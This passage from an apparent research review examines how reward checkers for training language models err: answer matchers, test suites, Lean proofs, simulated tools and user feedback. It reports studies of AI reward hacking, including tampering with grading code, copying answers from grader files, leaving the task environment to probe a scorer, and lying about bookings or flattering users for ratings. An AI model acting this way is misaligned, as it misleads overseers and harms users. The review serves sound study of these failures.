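For a reference answer of 10,000, the tolerance is 1, so 10,001 passes. The cascade rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Systematic false positives of this kind made accuracy level off in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, although a policy can gain reward from this one only on questions with large answers.

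### How often checkers reject real responses

Rewrites show which errors are possible, and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they occur. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the expected box. Two language models then re-marked these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

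One of the two models was Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted most near-empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests of judges. This weakness did little harm here because the second model had to agree. People checked 200 of the recovered responses and found only one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Since the model wrote about a million responses, the checker probably rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones.

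*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with that estimate. It tested three rule-based checkers on responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. On a general-science dataset, they rejected more than 40%. Science answers often contain units and words, and a rule-based checker may not match "180 minutes" to a reference answer of "3 hours".

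Language was also the most common cause in Xu and colleagues' data, ahead of formatting and notation. The rewrites Xin scored could not have revealed this because they vary an answer's notation but not its language. Fixing whitespace is easy and worthwhile, but it would leave many rejections in place.

These rejections can hide a policy's first successes. Early in one training run, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the questions. When language models marked the attempts again, that share fell to 35%. A policy learns nothing from a question when every attempt is marked wrong, so the checker was preventing it from learning from some of the questions it had just begun to solve.

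### Right answers reached by search

A correct final answer can also come from a method that the designer did not want to reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The intended solution uses number theory, but a model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root of the product and tried nearby numbers until one sequence worked. An answer checker gives both solutions full marks.

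The rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Across frontier models, shortcuts made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct.

Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But their figures also imply that it flagged about 17% of the solutions experts considered legitimate, and on the 300 expert-labelled solutions the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. On easier problems, or for models that rarely take shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber missed shortcuts, so the true rate could be lower than reported.

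The study tested existing models and did not train any. The shortcuts are errors only if the designer meant to reward the method, as with the opening section's example of a bug fix copied from the internet.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that passes can still be wrong on others. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, about 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Zhang's training study, described earlier, used similar extra tests and found that the original tests did little harm to a small policy, even though they let some wrong programs pass.

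The tests for a bug fix in a real repository leave much more behaviour unchecked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran every passing patch alongside the project's own fix and counted a task as hackable only if the two behaved differently on some input.

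| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, project's fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so a single "hackability rate" for a benchmark means little unless the attacker is specified. The right-hand column is the safer measure because two valid fixes may differ on inputs that the bug report never mentions. The last row is closer to training conditions because the first two attackers saw part of the project's fix, which a policy in training would not see. However, a policy gets many more attempts than the attacker did.

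Comparing the patches with the project's fix also showed that the study's earlier headline figure of about 28.5%, which Gupta and Joshi still quote, was too high. On three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable, the only passing patches were the same as the project's fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see that fix, it reproduced it in 31% of its passing "exploits", perhaps because the shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to fix the bug.

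Ordinary attempts, unlike deliberate attacks, show how often tests reward wrong work. Rajan examined the trajectories used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The developers had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of the 873 patches that Rajan could run and compare, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. Many differences were harmless, such as results in a different order. A language model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes, and other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. One wrong patch handled only the exact case in the tests, and another removed security checks from a login service. The same method gave 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, but no person labelled the cases in any of the three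 datasets.

Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a wrong fix. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from leading models with the reference and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. TestJack, another project, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how they treated differences from the reference. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but model reviewers then judged most of these differences harmless or unclear. TestJack rejects an attempt when it fails a new test that the reference passes, which is closer to counting every such difference. The true rate lies between 0.9% and 40%, and human review of a sample would narrow the range.

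### Test suites that reject right programs

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests with this flaw.

This is compatible with Rajan's audit of the same benchmark. OpenAI looked at tasks that models failed, where wrongly rejected solutions are most likely to turn up, while Rajan looked only for wrong patches that pass the tests. Neither audit measured both error rates, so together they do not show which error is more common.

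SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a cleaner replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, and says this is because they came from real software projects. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that a separate audit of every task found 15% to 24% unsolvable as written. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers chose.

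A programmer who writes tests for a fix that already exists can easily include such names without noticing. The tests then reward a policy that remembers the original code from its earlier training, but not one that repairs the bug in its own way. The reward therefore favours memory on tasks meant to teach debugging.

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Removing unfair tests makes a benchmark solvable but doesn't add the tests needed to catch wrong patches.

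Language models can also make errors when they write the missing tests. Rajan had one write tests for the hackable SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran them on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. In a run without this check, a language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of the eight hackable tasks, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs.

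Running the tests also made the repairs useful. Rajan later kept a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it, and found such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the coding agent's training data. This rule removes broken tests but can still keep a test that requires a particular class name, because the reference fix passes that too.

### Proof checkers

The case for trusting a program as a checker is strongest in formal proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of the proof language, verifies every logical step, and the studies here report no case in which it checked an invalid step and accepted it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the problem.

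For example, someone who formalises a problem about a whole number $n$ may get one inequality backwards and write

$$\forall n,\ (n > 5 \ \text{and}\ n < 3) \Rightarrow P(n).$$

No number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so the statement is true whatever $P$ is. A policy can prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The opposite mistake, leaving out a necessary condition, can make a statement false, and then no policy can earn the reward.

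Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both kinds of fault when they ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements, unprovable statements and loopholes in the code that runs the checker. The audit mechanically proved 398 of them. The rest may include harmless warnings, and a single statement can have several findings, so the total is not a count of broken problems.

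Faults in the surrounding code can also let a proof bypass the kernel. Rajan found that the grader for one task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, accepted a Lean file whose proof had avoided the kernel's normal check because of how the grader ran Lean.

Translating an answer into a formal statement can introduce errors even when the proof is sound. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that makes this translation and then tries to prove the statement. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Training with it still worked about as well as training with the answer key, and one model averaged 35.40 with the system and 35.56 with the key. As with the test suites in Zhang's study, a policy may gain little from a faulty translation on one problem if the same fault does not recur on the next.

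### Accurate checks of the wrong property

Other checkers have a specification error, which means they accurately test a property that is only a stand-in for what the designer wanted. Helff and colleagues studied this with inductive logic puzzles, in which a policy is given labelled examples and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "everything red belongs in the first group". The checker tests only whether the policy's answer gives the right labels, so a policy can pass by listing each object's label without finding any rule.

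Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with verifiable rewards gave a list of names instead of a real rule on up to 74% of hard puzzles. When Helff and colleagues used the checker as a reward, the assigned and intended rewards began to differ after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. A stricter checker kept the gap near zero by also testing the answer on a logically equivalent copy of the puzzle, such as one with the objects renamed. Unlike a real rule, a list of names fails on the copy.

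That repair was possible because a program can test whether an answer is a rule. Instruction following is harder to repair. Benchmarks such as IFBench add a checkable constraint to an ordinary request, for example that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, and a program checks only that constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation when it received a request alone. When the five-number constraint was added, the model replied with little more than five digits and passed.

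They then trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with these checks as the reward. The average share of constraints satisfied on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. But the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in all five configurations. A language model's ratings have their own biases, but a reply that consists of digits is easy to recognize as a bad answer.

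Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$, the most probable response maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The checker covers the first term, which is high when the response meets the constraint. The second term is high when the response is a natural answer to the request without the constraint, but the reward leaves this term out. Simply adding it to the reward produced a new exploit, because repeated phrases are also highly predictable.

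Their solution rewards predictability only within limits. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-probability of each answer, given the request alone, sets a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the checker's reward and $\ell$ is the same measure for a new response, the reward becomes

$$
r=\begin{cases}
v, & \ell<\ell_0\\
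v+0.1\ \text{if } v>0,\ \text{otherwise } 0, & \ell_0\le \ell\le \ell_1\\
0, & \ell>\ell_1.
\end{cases}
$$

With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of that from training on the checks alone, though part of that larger gain had come from answers nobody would want. The policies trained with this reward did better than the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on benchmarks with broader rubrics, while those trained on the checks alone did better in 14. The log-probability is still a proxy for quality. It can separate a normal answer from five digits or a repeated phrase, but it can't separate a true answer from a fluent false one.

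### Fuzzing a checker before training

Software engineers use fuzzing to look for faults in a program by feeding it many strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to reward checkers. A developer starts with tasks whose answers are known and generates altered responses in several categories, such as contradictory answers or the right value in the wrong place. The developer then runs each response through the checker and a stricter reference checker. Responses that only the first checker accepts show where it needs another check. After the repair, the developer repeats the process with alterations that were not used in the repair.

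One of Ray's examples grades tool calls, the structured messages an agent uses to operate other software. A checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 87.4% of wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 74.8%, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37.4%. Further checks for unexpected fields, duplicate fields and exact format reduced it to zero. A developer can use such a sequence to decide which check to add first.

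The error rates are weak evidence about real checkers, because Ray built the faulty checkers to be faulty and the strict ones to catch the same categories of error. The test on existing software was small. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses labelled wrong, and all ten contained the right value in ordinary prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A standard validator for structured data accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A fuzzing report that left out those inputs would have made the validator look perfect.

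Fuzzing can find faults that an attacker misses. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways and ran the real graders on the results. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that gave full reward when missing values replaced part of the answer. A coding agent told to attack the graders had finished its attempts on four of those five tasks, and all four attempts failed. The agent was looking for a way to get full reward without doing the work, while the damaged outputs tested how much error each grader would accept.

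Neither method replaces watching the training run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before training started, and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run. Some of the public environments exposed the answer to the agent, and others had tasks with no problem statement.

### Why some checkers reject and others accept

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. The programs here suggest why. An answer checker has one written form of the right answer and must recognise all the others, so it rejects correct answers written in ways its author did not foresee. A test suite covers only a few inputs, so it accepts code that fails on others. The tests in a real repository can make both kinds of error, because their author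 sampled only some of the behaviour and had one particular fix in mind. Model-written tests often reject good work because the tests themselves contain bugs.

Some checkers make few errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blind human audit of its checkers on 100 valid and 100 invalid results. The checkers accepted two of the invalid results and rejected two of the valid ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.96. The mistakes involved numerical tolerances and geometrically equivalent shapes. However, the developers made the test cases by altering known solutions, so the audit measured the checkers' accuracy before any policy had been trained to raise its score on them.

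## What goes wrong when the reward is what happened in the environment?

An agent rewarded for the results of its actions should gain nothing from confident wording, because a persuasive message doesn't change whether a ticket was booked. In a simulated environment, a program can check the end state, such as the contents of a booking database, right after every attempt, but the simulation or the check may be wrong. The reward can also come from a real consequence, such as a user's reaction, an edit that a developer keeps or a measured speed. These consequences need no simulation, but they often arrive late or not at all, and the agent can influence them.

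### Valid work that a state checker rejects

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop software by clicking and typing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 of the 150 runs (10.7%), the evaluator had rejected a successful run, and in another 7 (4.7%) the task was broken.

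| Benchmark | What the evaluator checks | Failed runs audited | Wrongly rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | An answer against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

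OSWorld's checkers rejected valid solutions that differed from the expected one. Answer checkers also do this when they reject "1/2" because the key has "0.5", but there are many more ways to complete a desktop task correctly. WorkArena's checkers made no detected errors, perhaps because business records have definite fields and values. But with only 24 runs, their true rate of wrong rejections could still be above 10%.

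These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they are not false-negative rates. If an agent passes 40 tasks out of 100 and 10.7% of its 60 failures were really successes, the evaluator rejected about 6 of 46 good runs, or 14%. If the agent passes only 10 tasks, the same percentage means the evaluator rejected about half of the good runs. Dong and colleagues did not audit runs marked as successes, so they have no estimate of false positives.

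When a checker wrongly rejects correct work, a policy in training can often adapt by switching to an approach that the checker accepts, as the policies did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Broken tasks can do more damage. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, so no honest attempt could succeed. If one attempt in a group of eight on such a task gets the reward by tampering with the check, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, and the policy can learn only tampering from that group.

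### Tools that announce changes they never make

A state check also relies on the simulated tools that write the state. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 tools that are supposed to change the state in four agent benchmarks. For most of the tools, they turned the description into precise conditions, called the tool, and compared the state before and after. They confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in a benchmark's grading.

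The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with simulated health records. When the agent sends a request to change a record, the software checks that the request is well formed and replies that it has executed the request successfully, but it doesn't change the record. The grader treats that reply as evidence, so the score depends only on whether the request had the right content. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

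The score may still reasonably measure whether an agent knows what to enter. But using it as a training reward could discourage agents from checking their work, because an agent that rereads the record will find the old values and may waste its remaining steps repeating a correct request.

The other benchmarks had less obvious mismatches. A car-rental tool in AgentDojo includes the end time in its confirmation message but does not save it, so the end time can't be verified from the saved state. In tau2-bench, a tool for adding mobile data is described as working only on active phone lines, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called it on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

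They then built 1,120 action sequences that used this tool on a suspended line. The evaluator rewarded every one but failed them once the tool was repaired. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so it may have had little effect on published scores. The defect matters more in training, because a policy tries many sequences that the benchmark's designers never planned.

Seven is probably an undercount. The automatic checker missed most of the defects planted to test it, usually because none of its trial calls triggered them. On tau2-bench, it could not test 96 of its 180 conditions.

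### Side effects outside the check

Even when the tools and the check both work, an agent can do damage that the reward does not measure. Let $F$ be the set of fields that the checker inspects, $s_F$ their final values and $s_F^*$ the values that the task requires. A simple state check then gives

$$r = \begin{cases} 1, & s_F = s_F^* \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Changes outside $F$ have no effect on the reward. If the task is to move a meeting to Tuesday and the check covers only that meeting, an agent could delete three other meetings to make room and still get full reward. Training would favour this method if it worked more often than finding a free slot.

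Bellibatlu and colleagues' conditions include frame clauses, which require everything outside the advertised effect to stay the same. A reward checker could enforce the same requirement by comparing the whole environment before and after an action. But correct actions have side effects too. Adding mobile data to a phone line also creates a bill, so a rule against all other changes would reject correct work. The designer has to list the permitted side effects, and any omission will cause false negatives.

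### Good end states reached the wrong way

Checking the end state also doesn't show how the agent got there. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reviewed its bug-fixing agents' trajectories and found that 4.32% had retrieved an existing solution. Of these, 72.34% passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all trajectories. Tampering with the evaluation code was more common, at 8.25%, but only 41.47% of those trajectories passed. The team had already closed several known leaks, which may explain the lower pass rate. Agents may also tamper mainly on tasks they cannot solve.

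*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models from four developers worked on multi-step tasks such as searching a log and building a small prediction model. A program then checked the record of their commands and file accesses for signs of cheating. In one run, the agent copied answers from a file meant for the grader, so its output was correct and only the record showed the shortcut.

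Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base but had mostly imitation training, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Hardening the environment, for example by removing the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without lowering task success. The drop was 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but Thaman tested finished models on a few dozen tasks each, whereas a policy in training has many thousands of attempts to find the remaining gaps.

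When a model cheats often, its score can depend mostly on how the evaluator treats the cheating. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

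| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which is also the natural choice for a training reward because the designer wants less cheating. This method may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The first two estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success.

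Agents may even leave the task's environment to find out how they will be graded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the automatic scorer, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. Broken tasks may therefore prompt cheating as well as reward it.

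### Failures that never enter the data

Training on real people's reactions removes the need for a simulation, but software still has to turn those reactions into a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this for Composer, the model in its code editor. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

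Cursor's Composer model often calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Suppose an agent would succeed on 20 of 100 hard requests and fail on 80. If it sends a broken call on 60 of those 80, and those attempts are not recorded, the data contain 20 successes and 20 failures. The recorded success rate rises from 20% to 50%, although users get no more help than before. The average recorded reward now estimates $\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{recorded}]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[r]$, and the agent's own behaviour determines which attempts are recorded.

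The broken calls were left out of the training data, so training could not directly reinforce them. They probably became more common because negative rewards made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, while nothing made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

In the second case, Composer could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. If the user's answer does not improve those odds, asking again is still better. Jackson and colleagues explain that nothing in the reward ever reversed this incentive, and that Composer would have made far fewer edits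 if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Questions are harder to correct for than deliberately broken calls, which are always failures. A question is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request, so a flat penalty on questions would teach the model to guess.

### Rare and late reactions

Most user replies contain little explicit judgement. The Qwen team studied 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its company used a coding assistant. A language-model judge labelled each user message by its attitude to the assistant's previous response, producing 535,737 labels. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

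Users who get what they wanted usually go straight to their next request, so a success often leaves no clear sign. The labelling also adds to the neutral share, because the team told the judge to choose neutral when in doubt. The judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but in only 18.7% of its neutral ones.

The team used these labels to train a model with a method called Span-KTO. A span $S$ is the assistant's whole response to one user message. The method compares the response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

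$$r_\theta(x,S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training raises this quantity for responses that got a positive reaction and lowers it for those that got a negative one. The model learns from neutral responses by ordinary imitation.

Span-KTO did better than imitating every response on all five of the team's benchmarks. The score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal software benchmark. Discarding the responses with negative reactions lowered the average over three SWE-bench versions from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a user may reject a long response over one mistake when the rest of it is worth learning from.

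These gains show that the reactions contain useful information, although the comparison used each method's best checkpoint. They are weaker evidence about how reactions would work as a live reward, because the sessions had already been recorded and the model could not influence the reactions it learned from.

Outcomes can also arrive long after the actions that led to them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider advice about relationships and hard decisions, where the results that matter, such as regret or progress towards a goal, may appear weeks later. If a user has exchanged fifty messages with a model by then, it is hard to tell which ones helped. They argue that training therefore falls back on the user's approval of the next reply, which is easy to collect. Effects on people other than the user mostly go unmeasured.

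Delayed feedback is less of a problem in coding. Cursor's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Influence over the person who responds

Unlike the contents of a database, a person's rating may change in response to flattery from an agent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how this can affect training. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

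In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Checking the booking database would have immediately shown that this claim was false.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and some gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could recognise these users from the conversation, so encouraging them did not reduce its reward from the other 98%. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not distinguish this model from the original.

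Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the policy stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding general safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The study used only simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how many real users give such feedback.

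OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

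Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so it was a poor check on whether the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

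### Are real outcomes harder to fake?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier for a model when the reward comes from real users. In a simulation, a successful cheat raises the score, but people with work to do will notice that something is wrong. *The Verification Horizon* makes a similar argument, on the grounds that users judge whether the work was useful to them.

For coding, this is fairly convincing. A developer whose program still crashes is unlikely to keep the edit, however well the agent explains it. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures probably overlap with the reward, as the ratings did in OpenAI's test, but it is harder to flatter a user into keeping an edit than into giving a thumbs-up.

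Jackson and colleagues also point out that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that raises it must be getting better. That is true by definition, but in both of Cursor's cases the reward did not truly capture what users wanted. Composer exploited the rules that turned users' reactions into a reward, so it did not need to fool anyone.

Measured speed has a similar weakness. A stopwatch is hard to argue with, but developers often reward something easier to count. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describes training a later model in simulated sessions with a penalty on effort:

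$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the model's tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ control the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the penalty is 2 at $x=3$, 4 at $x=8$ and 6 at $x=15$, so extra effort adds less to the penalty on a task that is already long. The penalty encouraged efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once. During training, the model also began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and the team sometimes had to add rewards to correct such behaviour. The report does not link the comments to the penalty, but a link is plausible because the formula can weight thinking and tool-call tokens differently, and moving reasoning into comments could then reduce the penalty.

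The argument for using real outcomes as rewards is strongest when people can use the result before they respond and when every attempt enters the data. A developer who runs the program before keeping an edit nearly meets the first condition. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation will learn at the airport that it was false, but the model may already have been trained on that thumbs-up.

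## Which source errs more when several grade the same work?

Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare because each study grades different work. Researchers have made fairer comparisons in mathematics, software repair and web browsing by giving several graders the same responses and checking their grades against one set of labels. For front-end code, the Qwen team trained policies with different judges and compared what the policies learned.

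Several of these studies report precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, and recall, the share of right responses that the grader accepts. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone because it also depends on how many of the responses were right, so a grader with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision.

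### Mathematics: rules first, then a model

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected two responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing their answers with the reference answers. On a sample of 1,000, which also included science questions, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The table shows averages over the four sets for responses from the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

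| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| String matcher from the VERL training software | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math checker | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Six general models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 0.97–0.99 | 0.76–0.94 |
| xVerify-3B, trained to output only a verdict | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| general-verifier, trained to reason before its verdict | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Math-Verify, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.98 | 0.96 |
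| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 14% rejection rate quoted earlier for rule-based checkers applies only to the string matcher. The other two checkers, which can parse formulas, rejected 7% to 8% of right answers.

General models that graded every response alone were hardly better than Math-Verify. The weakest, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, rejected 24% of right answers, apparently because small models overthink easy cases. The same model was useful as a second grader. In the last two rows, Math-Verify grades first and a model grades only the responses that Math-Verify rejects. The model can overturn only rejections, so recall rises and some wrong answers are accepted.

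Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with some of these graders. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0% at its best checkpoint. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected, the average reached 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Rechecking helped more on a general-science set, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of right answers. A policy trained on that set with Math-Verify alone scored 41.4% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 45.0% when general-verifier rechecked the rejections.

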